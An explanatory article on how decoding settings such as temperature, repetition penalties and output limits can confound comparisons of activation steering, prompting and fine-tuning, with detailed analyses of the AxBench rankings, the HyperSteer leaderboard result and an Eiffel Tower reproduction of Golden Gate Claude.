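# How Decoding Settings Affect Comparisons of Steering, Prompting and Fine-Tuning

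## What is compared, and how a setting can distort the comparison

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers have three common ways to change how a model behaves, for example to make it more polite or to make it keep bringing up a certain subject. They can give it instructions (prompting), train it further on examples (fine-tuning), or alter its internal computations while it writes (steering). To compare these methods, they have the model generate answers under each one and score the answers. But the scores also depend on settings that aren't part of any of the methods, such as how randomly each token is chosen and how long an answer may be. Such a setting can change which method scores highest.

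### Three ways to get a lighthouse into an answer

Suppose we want a model to mention lighthouses in every answer, which is a silly task but one where success is easy to see. If a user asks how to keep bread fresh, a good answer gives sound advice about bread and also mentions a lighthouse.

Prompting adds a sentence such as "mention lighthouses in every answer" to the text the model reads, without changing the model itself. Fine-tuning uses questions paired with answers that mention lighthouses to adjust the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, until such answers become likely. One variant, reinforcement learning (RL), rewards good answers instead of using example answers.

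Steering leaves the weights alone. As the model reads and writes, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, an activation. The experimenter runs the model on texts about lighthouses and on texts about other things, averages the activations at one layer for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a vector that stands, roughly, for "lighthouse". During generation the experimenter adds it back in, so that an activation a becomes

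a + λ·s

where s is the vector and λ, the steering strength, sets how large the push is. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) the addition happens at layer 13, at every step of generation, with λ = 1 unless stated otherwise. The vector can also come from elsewhere, for instance from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits activations into many separate features.

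Steering strength is hard to set. A push that is too weak has no visible effect, and one that is too strong ruins the text. According to the theoretical analysis in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), too strong a push concentrates probability on a few tokens or makes the output stop depending on the prompt. The answer to the bread question might then be something like "lighthouse lighthouse lighthouse".

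Researchers who care about what a model writes have to let it generate text, so they have to choose decoding settings. They could avoid this by giving the model multiple-choice questions and measuring the probability of each option, but the results may not match what the model writes. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model steered towards accepting changes to its own programming. The model authorised the change when offered options A and B, but when asked the same thing without the options, it wrote that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

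### From logits to text

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a number, the logit; the higher the logit, the likelier the token. The software divides the logits by the temperature T and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), or for short p_i ∝ exp(z_i/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the model has written "Keep the loaf in a" and only three tokens could come next.

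| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bag | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| box | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| lighthouse | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Halving the temperature lowers the probability of "lighthouse" from about one in eleven to one in sixty. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches one. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software treats that setting as greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

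Many set-ups then cut off the unlikely tokens, usually with top-p, or nucleus, sampling. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest, and rescales what is left. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, "bag" and "box" together hold 0.91, so only they remain and "lighthouse" drops out. Their rescaled probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Some set-ups also apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens already in the text. The software draws one token from what remains, appends it to the text, and runs the step again. Generation stops when the model produces a special end token or the text reaches the output limit.

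When a model's answer is sampled, chance can determine whether steering appears to have worked. In one example, Pres and colleagues steered a model towards short-sighted choices. At the decisive point, the far-sighted "latter" and the short-sighted "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39. The sampled answer was far-sighted, so a reader would have judged the steering a failure, but another random seed could have produced the short-sighted answer from the same steered model.

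Experimenters sometimes leave these settings at the software's defaults, so two laboratories that both report using the defaults may have decoded differently. In the widely used library vLLM, the sampling settings default to temperature 1 and an output limit of 16 tokens. Hugging Face's library, documented in *Generation*, decodes greedily unless the user or the model's configuration turns sampling on, and it takes the temperature from a configuration file that comes with the model.

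Two more settings, the system prompt and the chat template, take effect before the model generates its first token. A system prompt gives general instructions for how the model should behave, usually at the start of a conversation. A chat template formats the conversation as a single sequence of tokens, with control tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two chat models that were fine-tuned from the same base model but need different control tokens, and warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. The template can also contain other switches. In the experiments of *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), it stops one model from writing out its reasoning before it answers. Decoding settings, system prompt and chat template together make up the generation settings.

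### Scoring the text

Reading thousands of answers about bread is slow, so researchers usually use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores each answer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a scoring scheme that several later steering papers have adopted. The judge gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it incorporates the concept, how closely it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The judge's instructions give "incomprehensible or repetitive" text as an example of a 0 for fluency.

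The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks c, i and f:

H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), with H = 0 if any mark is 0

| Marks | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The scheme is meant to deny credit to a model that expresses the concept but fails at everything else. A model that only repeats "lighthouse" would get full marks for the concept, and an ordinary average would give it credit for that. Wu and colleagues show scored answers to a question about natural selection, where the concept was positive sentiment. The prompted answer got 1 for concept and 2 for each of the other criteria, for an overall score of 1.5. An answer steered with an SAE feature got 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2. An answer steered with another kind of vector was gibberish and got 1, 0 and 0,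 for an overall score of 0.

The drawback is that a single 0 makes the whole score 0, so small improvements from 0 count heavily. Raising fluency from 0 to 1 takes an answer with marks 2, 2, 0 from 0 to 1.5, and one with marks 2, 1, 0 from 0 to 1.2. Under an ordinary average, the same improvement would add 0.33 in either case. A prompted answer that already has a 2 for fluency cannot gain from better fluency. If a change of settings improved one steered answer in five in this way, the steering method's average would rise by 0.24 to 0.3 on a scale that ends at 2, while the prompting average stayed the same. The gibberish answer, however, would still score 0 with better fluency, because it also had a 0 for relating to the instruction.

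The harmonic mean also hides which mark collapsed. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses it to compare prompting with steering, on a scale that runs higher than 2. Prompting stays at about 3.0 whether the target behaviour is broad or very specific. Steering with a difference of averages, the lighthouse recipe above, falls from 2.76 for broad behaviours to 0.07 for very specific ones. The 0.07 alone doesn't show whether the behaviour disappeared or the sentences became incoherent. Different decoding might fix incoherent sentences, but it wouldn't restore a missing behaviour.

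### Methods run under different settings

Write a score as S(method, settings). What a reader wants to know is how S changes with the method. Trouble starts when steering runs under settings X and prompting under settings Y, because the observed gap then has two parts:

S(steering, X) − S(prompting, Y) = [S(steering, X) − S(prompting, X)] + [S(prompting, X) − S(prompting, Y)]

The first bracket is the intended comparison. The second is the effect of the change in settings on prompting alone. This is confounding in the strict sense, because the method and the settings varied together and their effects cannot be separated from the data.

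Decoding settings often differ between published results. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, listed the settings behind the published scores of about twenty models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7 and output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. When they varied the temperature of nine models between 0 and 1 and kept everything else fixed, accuracy changed by up to 15%, which is more than many of the improvements reported in this area.

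Differences in decoding settings also make it hard to compare scores across steering papers. The original AxBench run sampled at temperature 1. *UniSteer* (2026) uses the benchmark at temperature 0 with a limit of 256 tokens, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses it with greedy decoding and a limit of 300 tokens. These settings are defensible within each paper, but if scores from all three were copied into one table, the differences between them could reflect decoding settings as well as methods.

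Sometimes the baseline is run with the weaker settings. The post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) reviewed seven popular papers on RL fine-tuning. In most of them, the model's score before training was well below what other evaluations had found for the same model. The likely causes were prompt format, temperature, output limit and the method of extracting the final answer. One of the seven papers had reported that even random rewards raised a model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points. It put the model's score before training at about 49%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%.

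This evidence may be damning, but a commenter on the post pointed out that better settings might add 15 points to the trained model too. The gain from training would then still be about 21 points. If better settings help only the untrained model, the gain shrinks to about six. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should run both models under the same settings, but as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. Their case shows that the published gains are poorly supported, but not how large the real gains are.

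### The same settings for every method

The obvious remedy is to run every method under the same decoding configuration. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), a paper on steering models towards cultural knowledge, uses greedy decoding "to minimize confounding factors", on the grounds that random sampling would blur the effect of the steering. This is a sound way to remove noise, but it may not make a comparison between methods fair, as an invented example shows.

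| | Settings X | Settings Y |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Prompting | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A careless experimenter who runs steering under Y and prompting under X finds steering ahead by 0.2. The reverse mix puts prompting ahead by 0.4. Equal settings get rid of both errors. But under X prompting wins by 0.3, and under Y steering wins by 0.1, and each of those comparisons is perfectly controlled. Moving from X to Y adds 0.5 to steering and 0.1 to prompting. That difference of 0.4 is the interaction, and no amount of care within one column will reveal it. (An interaction can also be harmless. Had prompting scored 1.3 under Y, it would have won in both columns and only the margin would have changed.)

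A single generation step can produce such a reversal. At some point in the bread answer, the prompted model might give "bag" a probability of 0.50, "lighthouse" 0.45 and "box" 0.05, while the steered model gives "lighthouse" 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each. When sampling at temperature 1, the prompted model produces "lighthouse" more often, 45% of the time against 40%. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, the steered model produces "lighthouse" every time and the prompted model never does.

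Repetition adds to this over a long answer. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again. Strong steering concentrates probability on a few tokens, which makes such loops more likely. A setting that breaks loops should therefore help a steered model more than a prompted one that was already writing normally. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, applies a repetition penalty of 1.45 to all its steered text because steering can cause loops. This is reasonable when the aim is readable sentences, but a comparison with prompting would need to check how the penalty affects the prompted text.

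Fine-tuning provides direct evidence that temperature can affect two models differently. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after RL training. Above temperature 1.0, the untrained model's score dropped as its text became less coherent, while the trained model's stayed fairly stable. The paper uses a temperature of 0.6 because both models did well there. Running both models at a high temperature instead would have made the training look better.

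The same work shows that two models sampled at the same temperature can differ in randomness. On one set of competition problems, the trained model's output had an entropy (a measure of how spread out the token probabilities are) of only 0.22 at temperature 0.6. Raising the temperature to 0.9 brought its entropy to 0.47, about the same as the untrained model's at temperature 0.6. "The same settings" could therefore mean the same temperature or the same entropy, and matching entropy here requires a higher temperature for the trained model.

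Decoding settings may not explain every weakness of steering, so their effect on it has to be measured case by case. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), which steers the tense and aspect of verbs, tried nucleus sampling at temperature 0.7 because steering raises the risk of degenerate text. The change had no consistent effect on how often steering succeeded or how often the text degenerated.

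### Settings chosen by looking at the scores

If no single configuration treats all methods alike, each method could use its own best settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend this for temperature and top-p. *Decoding Decoded* (Garces Arias, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds that the best decoding settings vary across models and tasks, which lends the approach some support. But the search for those settings can also favour a method.

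Luck can also distort the comparison, because every measured score is the true score plus some error. If researchers try several equally good configurations on the test questions and report the highest score, that score will be too high on average. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the expected excess is 0.56σ for the best of two configurations and 1.87σ for the best of twenty. Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the configuration on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

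The tuning budget, the number of configurations each method gets to try, is a separate concern because a longer search can also find settings that really are better. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) compares its new steering method with older ones, but tunes only some of the older ones. For those with a comparable strength parameter, it tries several strengths and keeps the best result for each model and task. For the others, it uses the settings from their original papers, which may suit other models.

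Unequal tuning budgets can distort a comparison, as a dispute over decoding methods shows. Min-p, a way of cutting off unlikely tokens, was proposed as an improvement on top-p. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) found that in one of the original evaluations, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and about ten times as much as plain temperature sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues ran their own large sweep on a set of school mathematics problems, drew equal numbers of configurations for each sampler, from 1 to 100, and found that min-p's advantage disappeared when they compared the best scores. After the original researchers objected to the prompt format, they repeated the sweep with the standard format, and min-p came out ahead for 2 of 12 models.

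## AxBench: a ranking made at temperature 1 with no penalty

Later papers on steering often compare their results with a ranking from AxBench, the benchmark that introduced the three-mark scoring scheme. Wu and colleagues built it because earlier tests of steering had covered only a few methods on small tasks. They found that prompting beat every steering method, and fine-tuning came second. They used only one decoding configuration for this ranking, temperature 1 with no repetition penalty, and mentioned in an appendix that other configurations changed the scores.

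### The design

AxBench uses the instruction-tuned versions of Google's open models Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B. Wu and colleagues steered at two layers in each model (10 and 20 in the 2B, 20 and 31 in the 9B), which makes four tasks of 500 concepts each. They took the concepts from automatically written labels of SAE features, so many are odd things to want in an answer, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment" or the syntax of C and C++.

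For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote 72 example answers that contain the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers for contrast. For the test, Wu and colleagues drew 10 instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of everyday requests to chatbots. The steered model answered each instruction at 14 steering strengths, in at most 128 tokens (about 100 words). GPT-4o-mini judged the resulting 70,000 answers per task for each steering method. Wu and colleagues used five of the ten instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other five to calculate the published score, which averages about 2,500 answers per task.

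For prompting, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a prompt to elicit the concept and placed it before the instruction. They compared this with three kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts all the weights. LoRA keeps the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations, so one could also call it steering, but Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning.

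AxBench introduced one of the steering methods, ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector per concept both to detect the concept and to make the example answers likely. DiffMean uses the difference of averages described in the lighthouse example. The SAE method adds the vector of the SAE feature whose label supplied the concept.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
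|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| SFT | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting is clearly first only on the larger model. On the smaller model it is nearly level with LoReFT, 0.003 behind on one task and 0.009 ahead on the other. The order of ReFT-r1 and LoRA also changes from task to task. The SFT scores cover only 20 concepts because repeating full fine-tuning 500 times would have taken too much compute. DiffMean and SAE steering score far below prompting and fine-tuning on every task.

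### The argument for temperature 1

In unpublished trial runs, Wu and colleagues saw decoding choices raise or lower each method's scores. They kept temperature 1 and no penalty because they believed that this reflects "typical user interaction with language models". Steering papers often apply repetition or frequency penalties, which Wu and colleagues called "not the fairest setting" because normal users don't apply them. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, a later example, combines a repetition penalty of 1.45 with temperature 0.95, top-p 0.85 and a limit of the 30 most likely tokens at each step, a combination that few people who chat with a model will encounter.

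The argument is partly right. If steered text is readable only with a penalty, needing the penalty is a weakness of steering, and a benchmark that applied the penalty to every method would hide that weakness. Wu and colleagues also had no obvious motive to handicap steering, since their new method was a steering method.

But a setting that is typical for users can still make a comparison between methods unfair. The company that runs a chat service chooses the temperature, and if it shipped a steered model, it could add a repetition penalty for all its users. Wu and colleagues cite no evidence about which settings are common. They also didn't apply their standard of typical use to the output limit, since users rarely have their answers cut off after 128 tokens.

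The paper's one example of an effect is that perplexity rises "more drastically" with repetition penalties. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so a low value usually counts as good. But text stuck in a loop also has low perplexity, because each repetition makes the next one more likely. A penalty that broke the loop would raise the perplexity and improve the text. Perplexity also isn't part of the AxBench score, so we can't tell from the example whether a penalty would have moved steering up or down the ranking.

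### How large the effect would have to be

AxBench reports no scores for other decoding settings, so the paper doesn't show how large their effect is. We can still work out how large it would have to be to change the ranking.

Suppose better decoding rescues some steered answers by raising their fluency from 0 to 1. As shown above, this typically raises an answer's overall score from 0 to between 1.2 and 1.5. Even if prompting gained nothing from better decoding, 49% to 61% of all SAE-steered answers would have to be rescued for SAE steering to match prompting on average. For DiffMean, the range is 44% to 55%. A penalty seems unlikely to rescue that many. But ReFT-r1 is only 0.065 behind prompting at layer 10 of the small model, so rescuing about one answer in twenty would be enough there.

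The separate marks give some idea of how much a decoding change could help steering. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran AxBench with the original evaluation script and published the average for each mark in *Steer Like the LLM*. One of their methods closely resembles ReFT-r1 and has almost the same overall score on the 9B model at layer 20. Its fluency averages 1.02, against 1.13 for prompting. The gap in relevance to the instruction is much wider, 1.34 against 1.86. A decoding change that improved only this method's fluency would leave most of the gap between it and prompting.

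Prompting averages only 1.13 out of 2 for fluency, so prompted answers could also gain from better decoding. An answer with marks of 1 for concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency scores 1.2 overall, and with a fluency mark of 2 it would score 1.5. If a lower temperature made every method's text more fluent, prompting might gain as much as steering or more.

On the small model, another of Heyman and Vandeputte's methods produced answers about as fluent and relevant as the prompted ones, but its concept mark averaged only 0.35, so its overall score was 0.31. Changing the decoding settings can't repair fluency that already matches prompting, but it could still affect the score indirectly by changing which steering strength is chosen.

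### The strength search depends on the decoding

AxBench picks the steering strength for each concept from answers generated at temperature 1 with no penalty. For example, a lighthouse vector might work well at strength 2, but at strength 4 bring in the lighthouse more clearly and make the text loop. The search would pick 2 without a penalty, but might pick 4 with a penalty that stops the loops, which would raise the concept score. Measuring how steering performs under other decoding settings therefore requires repeating the whole search, because regenerating the answers at the old strengths would understate what steering could gain.

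The search is also noisy. If we assume that the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is plausible on this scale, an average over five answers has a standard error of 0.31. With 14 strengths to compare, the search will often pick one that scored well by chance. This doesn't inflate the final score, which comes from the other five instructions. But steering is then tested at a worse strength than the best one available, a disadvantage that prompting doesn't have. Sampling at temperature 1 adds to the noise, and so does the judge, which Wu and colleagues also ran at temperature 1.

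In another respect the search favours steering, which gets 14 tries per concept. Prompting gets one prompt, written by GPT-4o-mini from a fixed template, and Wu and colleagues score a single generation because there is no strength to choose. Prompting won anyway, so this imbalance can't explain the original result, but it is a problem for any comparison in which a steering method comes out ahead.

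### Answers cut off at 128 tokens

A limit of 128 tokens cuts many answers off in mid-sentence. This could have distorted the ranking, because a method that produces longer answers would have more of them cut off. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues told the judge to ignore completeness when scoring fluency, and their printed examples suggest that this works. The prompted answer about natural selection ends with "It's a beautiful" and the SAE-steered one ends with "The variety of attendees", yet both received full marks for fluency.

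The instruction keeps the judge from marking an answer down for being cut off, but the judge still sees only the first 128 tokens. If a steered text would have started looping at token 200, AxBench would still score it as fluent. If a prompted text would have introduced the concept only in its last paragraph, AxBench would score the concept as absent.

### HyperSteer's lead of 0.016

Wu and colleagues keep a public leaderboard where other researchers can submit scores. It lists one score per task and an average, but has no column for decoding settings. In November 2025, a steering method called HyperSteer ranked first. At layer 20, it scored 1.091 on the 9B model, compared with 1.075 for prompting, and 0.742 on the 2B model, compared with 0.731 for prompting.

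The averages overstate HyperSteer's lead over prompting, because HyperSteer's 0.917 covers only these two tasks while prompting's 0.894 covers all four. On the same two tasks, prompting averages 0.903.

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, trained a second network to produce the steering vectors. It takes a description of the concept and the steered model's activations on the user's instruction, and outputs a vector for that combination. For the 2B model, the second network has about as many weights as the model it steers. They generated text at temperature 1, following AxBench, and took the other methods' scores from the AxBench paper, so decoding settings shouldn't confound this comparison.

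Even so, the 0.016 gap is small enough to be due to chance. With the standard deviation of 0.7 assumed above, an average over 2,500 answers has a standard error of 0.014, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of 0.02. This estimate is rough because both methods are tested on the same concepts and answers about one concept resemble each other. Raising about 30 of one method's 2,500 answers from an overall score of 0 to between 1.2 and 1.5 would be enough to create or erase the gap.

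Two other results support this. Heyman and Vandeputte report an overall score of 1.054 for prompting on this task, presumably from their own run. That is 0.021 below the published 1.075, a difference larger than HyperSteer's lead, even though the evaluation script was the same. Sun and colleagues also tested prompting on 500 other concepts, where it scored 1.091, the same as HyperSteer's score on the original concepts.

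On those other concepts, which it had not seen in training, HyperSteer scored only 0.934. On the same concepts with the small model, HyperSteer scored 0.608 and prompting scored 0.762. HyperSteer trailed prompting by about 0.15 on both models, roughly ten times the 0.016 lead on the leaderboard. Sun and colleagues describe their method as "on par" with prompting, which is fair for concepts it was trained on. A change of temperature, an added penalty or a second run with the same settings could easily reverse a gap of 0.016.

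### Steering ahead without a change of decoding

Some steering methods have since beaten prompting on AxBench by wider margins. The method in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), which trains steering vectors on preferences between answers, scores 0.756 on the leaderboard at layer 10 of the small model, where prompting scores 0.698. But it scores lower than prompting on the other three tasks, and the paper describes the overall result as a reduced gap with prompting.

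Heyman and Vandeputte's best method leads on both tasks they tried. They observed that a prompt strongly changes the activations of some tokens and barely changes others, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally hard. So they trained small edits at every layer to reproduce the effect of a prompt, with a strength that varies from token to token. The method scores 1.120 on the 9B model and 0.871 on the 2B model, against the published 1.075 and 0.731 for prompting. Its lead of 0.140 on the 2B model is much harder to attribute to chance than HyperSteer's lead. The lead on the 2B model comes from the concept score, which is 1.06 against 0.72 for prompting. The score for relevance to the instruction is lower than prompting's, at 1.43 against 1.76.

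Heyman and Vandeputte used the AxBench set-up, so steering overtook prompting without a penalty. The unpublished decoding effects, whatever they were, did not keep steering in general behind. Better methods closed the gap, and better feature selection has closed part of it for SAEs.

Two things besides decoding may have helped the trained methods. Prompting still had only one prompt per concept, and GPT-4o-mini both wrote the example answers and judged the results. Sun and colleagues got higher scores training on GPT-4o-mini's answers than on Gemma's own. They suspected that either Gemma's answers were worse or the judge gives higher scores to text that resembles its own. A prompted Gemma model writes in its own style, so it would not benefit from such a bias.

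Heyman and Vandeputte also compared the methods on IFEval, a test in which a program checks whether answers obey formatting instructions. They used greedy decoding for every method. The 9B model followed 85.7% of instructions when prompted and 71.9% with their best steering method. So on the same model, prompting wins under greedy decoding and steering wins at temperature 1. The data don't show whether temperature contributed to this reversal, because the task, the scoring and the way of setting the steering strength also changed. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute steering's lower IFEval score to instructions that are too complex for their simple edits.

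### AxBench under other settings

Later papers reuse AxBench's concepts or scoring, but not always its decoding settings. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) stays close to the original, though it runs the judge at temperature 0. It uses greedy decoding only to test how much the results depend on the choice of training examples, so that random sampling isn't mistaken for an effect of the examples. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) differs more. It searches the same range of strengths that Wu and colleagues list for some of their SAE runs, from 0.4 to 100, but it has the model continue 16 neutral openings instead of answering instructions, and it drops the relevance score.

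| Work | Decoding | Output limit | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | temperature 1 | 128 | 500 per task |
| *Does Steering Break Your Model?* | temperature 1 | 128 | 500 |
| *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* | temperature 0.8, top-p 0.95 | 50 | its own set |
| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* | greedy, repetition penalty 1.0 | 300 | 50 |
| *UniSteer* | temperature 0 | 256 | 10 |

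A repetition penalty of 1.0 has no effect because it multiplies by one, but reporting it lets readers know that there was no penalty. Papers also differ in how they search for a steering strength. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which argues that SAEs can beat simple baselines after all, tries 20 strengths on 20 instructions.

*UniSteer* comes closest to a test of the ranking at temperature 0. It trains a single network to rewrite activations to fit a text description, and compares it with older methods on Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 7B. In that order, LoReFT scores 0.42, 0.56 and 0.60, and steering with a difference of averages scores 0.04, 0.14 and 0.11. The wide gap between these two methods in the original ranking therefore also appears at temperature 0. This is only weak evidence that decoding doesn't affect the gap, because the models changed along with the temperature.

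The smaller gaps are less informative. Each score is based on at most 100 answers, from ten concepts with ten instructions each, so its standard error would be about 0.07 under the assumption used above. UniSteer's own method beats LoReFT by 0.18 on the 1.5B model and by 0.08 on the 7B model, but trails it by 0.06 on the 1B model. The comparison has no prompting baseline, so it can't show whether prompting would keep its lead over steering at temperature 0.

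## The Eiffel Tower Llama: changing the decoding to help a steered model

In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet steered with an SAE feature so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge or answered as if it were the bridge. Anthropic shut the demo down after 24 hours. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce it with the Eiffel Tower and an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. He wanted to know why the demo had worked so well when SAE steering had done so badly in AxBench. His steered model often got stuck repeating itself, so he lowered the temperature and added a repetition penalty, which Wu and colleagues had declined to do. The text became more fluent, but prompting still worked better.

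### The search for a strength

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, lists Eiffel Tower features in many of the model's 32 layers. Louapre started with the only clear one in layer 15, because researchers commonly expect middle layers to represent more abstract concepts. He first tried different strengths by hand and found that the one that worked depended on the question. At strength 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as though it were a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced gibberish. But when he asked for business ideas, strength 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower.

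To find the best compromise, he tried steering strengths from 0 to about 14. His steering vector has length 1, so the strength is the length of the vector added to the model's activations. The length, or norm, of the activations themselves grows with depth and roughly equals the layer number, so it is about 15 at layer 15. He stayed below that because a longer vector would overwhelm the activations. At each strength, the model answered 50 prompts at temperature 1, in at most 256 tokens. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, judged the answers by the AxBench scheme.

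Below strength 5, the model behaved almost as if it were unsteered. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the Eiffel Tower, while its fluency and its relevance to the instruction dropped abruptly. Most of the change came between 7 and 9, or around half the activation norm. At higher strengths, the output collapsed into patterns like "E E E E E", and the concept score fell as well because the output no longer mentioned the tower.

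The best strength was 8.5, which is 1.8 times the feature's highest activation in the Neuronpedia data (4.77). The overall score at that strength was about 0.45. Anthropic had reported using 5 to 10 times the maximum, which here would mean strengths of roughly 25 to 50. Louapre found that strengths above 20 almost always gave gibberish, and he couldn't explain the discrepancy.

The choice of 8.5 is imprecise. If single scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7, as assumed for AxBench, an average over 50 answers has a standard error of 0.10. Louapre's curve of the overall score was very noisy, so a strength of 8 or 9 might be just as good.

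### 0.44 against 1.67

Louapre then compared steering at 8.5 with prompting on 400 instructions, half of the Alpaca-Eval collection, and raised the output limit to 512 tokens. He doesn't state the temperature for this run, but it was presumably still 1. The steered model had the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." For the prompted model, he added an instruction to include a clearly recognisable reference to the Eiffel Tower in every response, whatever the topic.

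Prompting scored 1.67 overall and steering 0.44. For fluency, prompting averaged 1.55 and steering 0.78. The other marks for steering, next to the approximate values from the sweep, were:

| Steering at strength 8.5 | Sweep: 50 prompts, 256 tokens | Comparison: 400 prompts, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Relevance to the instruction | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Fluency | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.45 | 0.44 |

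Louapre attributed the low fluency to repetition and awkward phrasing. He measured repetition as the share of three-word sequences in an answer that are repeats. The steered answers averaged 0.27, and he regards anything above 0.2 in a short answer as a likely problem.

Most of the steered answers scored 0, although the overall score was 0.44. Each answer's score is the harmonic mean of its marks for concept, instruction and fluency, which is 0 if any mark is 0 and at least 1 otherwise. An average of 0.44 therefore means that at least 56% of the answers got a 0 for at least one of them. Different decoding could raise the score a lot if those answers failed because they were stuck in a loop that it could break.

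But making the text more fluent and relevant could not, by itself, have raised steering to prompting's score of 1.67. With full marks for both, an answer with a concept mark of 1 would score 1.5, and one with a 2 would score 2. With an average concept mark of 1.03, the overall score could not exceed 1.52. Even then, steering would need an average concept mark of at least 1.34 to match prompting, so the model also had to mention the tower more often or more clearly.

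### Clamping instead of adding

Before he changed the decoding, Louapre changed the steering itself. Ordinary steering adds the same push whatever the activation already contains. Clamping sets the amount of the feature to a fixed value. The code of his chat demo on Hugging Face does this by first removing whatever part of the activation already points along the steering vector:

a − (a·s)s + λ·s

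Here a·s is the amount of "Eiffel Tower" already in the activation a. If that amount is 3, adding at strength 8.5 raises it to 11.5, which might be enough to produce gibberish, while clamping sets it to 8.5. If the amount is −3, adding raises it to only 5.5, while clamping still sets it to 8.5.

Anthropic had used clamping for Golden Gate Claude, but Wu and colleagues had found it less effective than adding on the Gemma models. In Louapre's test, clamping raised the concept score without lowering the others. He hypothesizes that the model has features that suppress the Eiffel Tower when it comes up too often, and that clamping overrides them. If clamping had helped mainly by preventing the model from being steered too strongly, fluency should have risen too, but it didn't. The different result on Gemma might also come from the model or the concept.

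### Temperature 0.5 and a penalty of 1.1

With clamping in place, Louapre lowered the temperature to 0.5 and set a repetition penalty of 1.1. Repetition was a reasonable target because, in the sweep, its correlation with both fluency and relevance was −0.90. But those correlations can't show that reducing repetition would improve the text, because stronger steering increases repetition and also damages the text in other ways. Changing the decoding while keeping the steering fixed was a better test.

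Repetition decreased, fluency clearly rose, and the concept score did not fall. Louapre writes once that relevance was unharmed and once that it improved, so the gain in relevance was probably small. He states the direction of these changes in the text but shows their size only in a bar chart.

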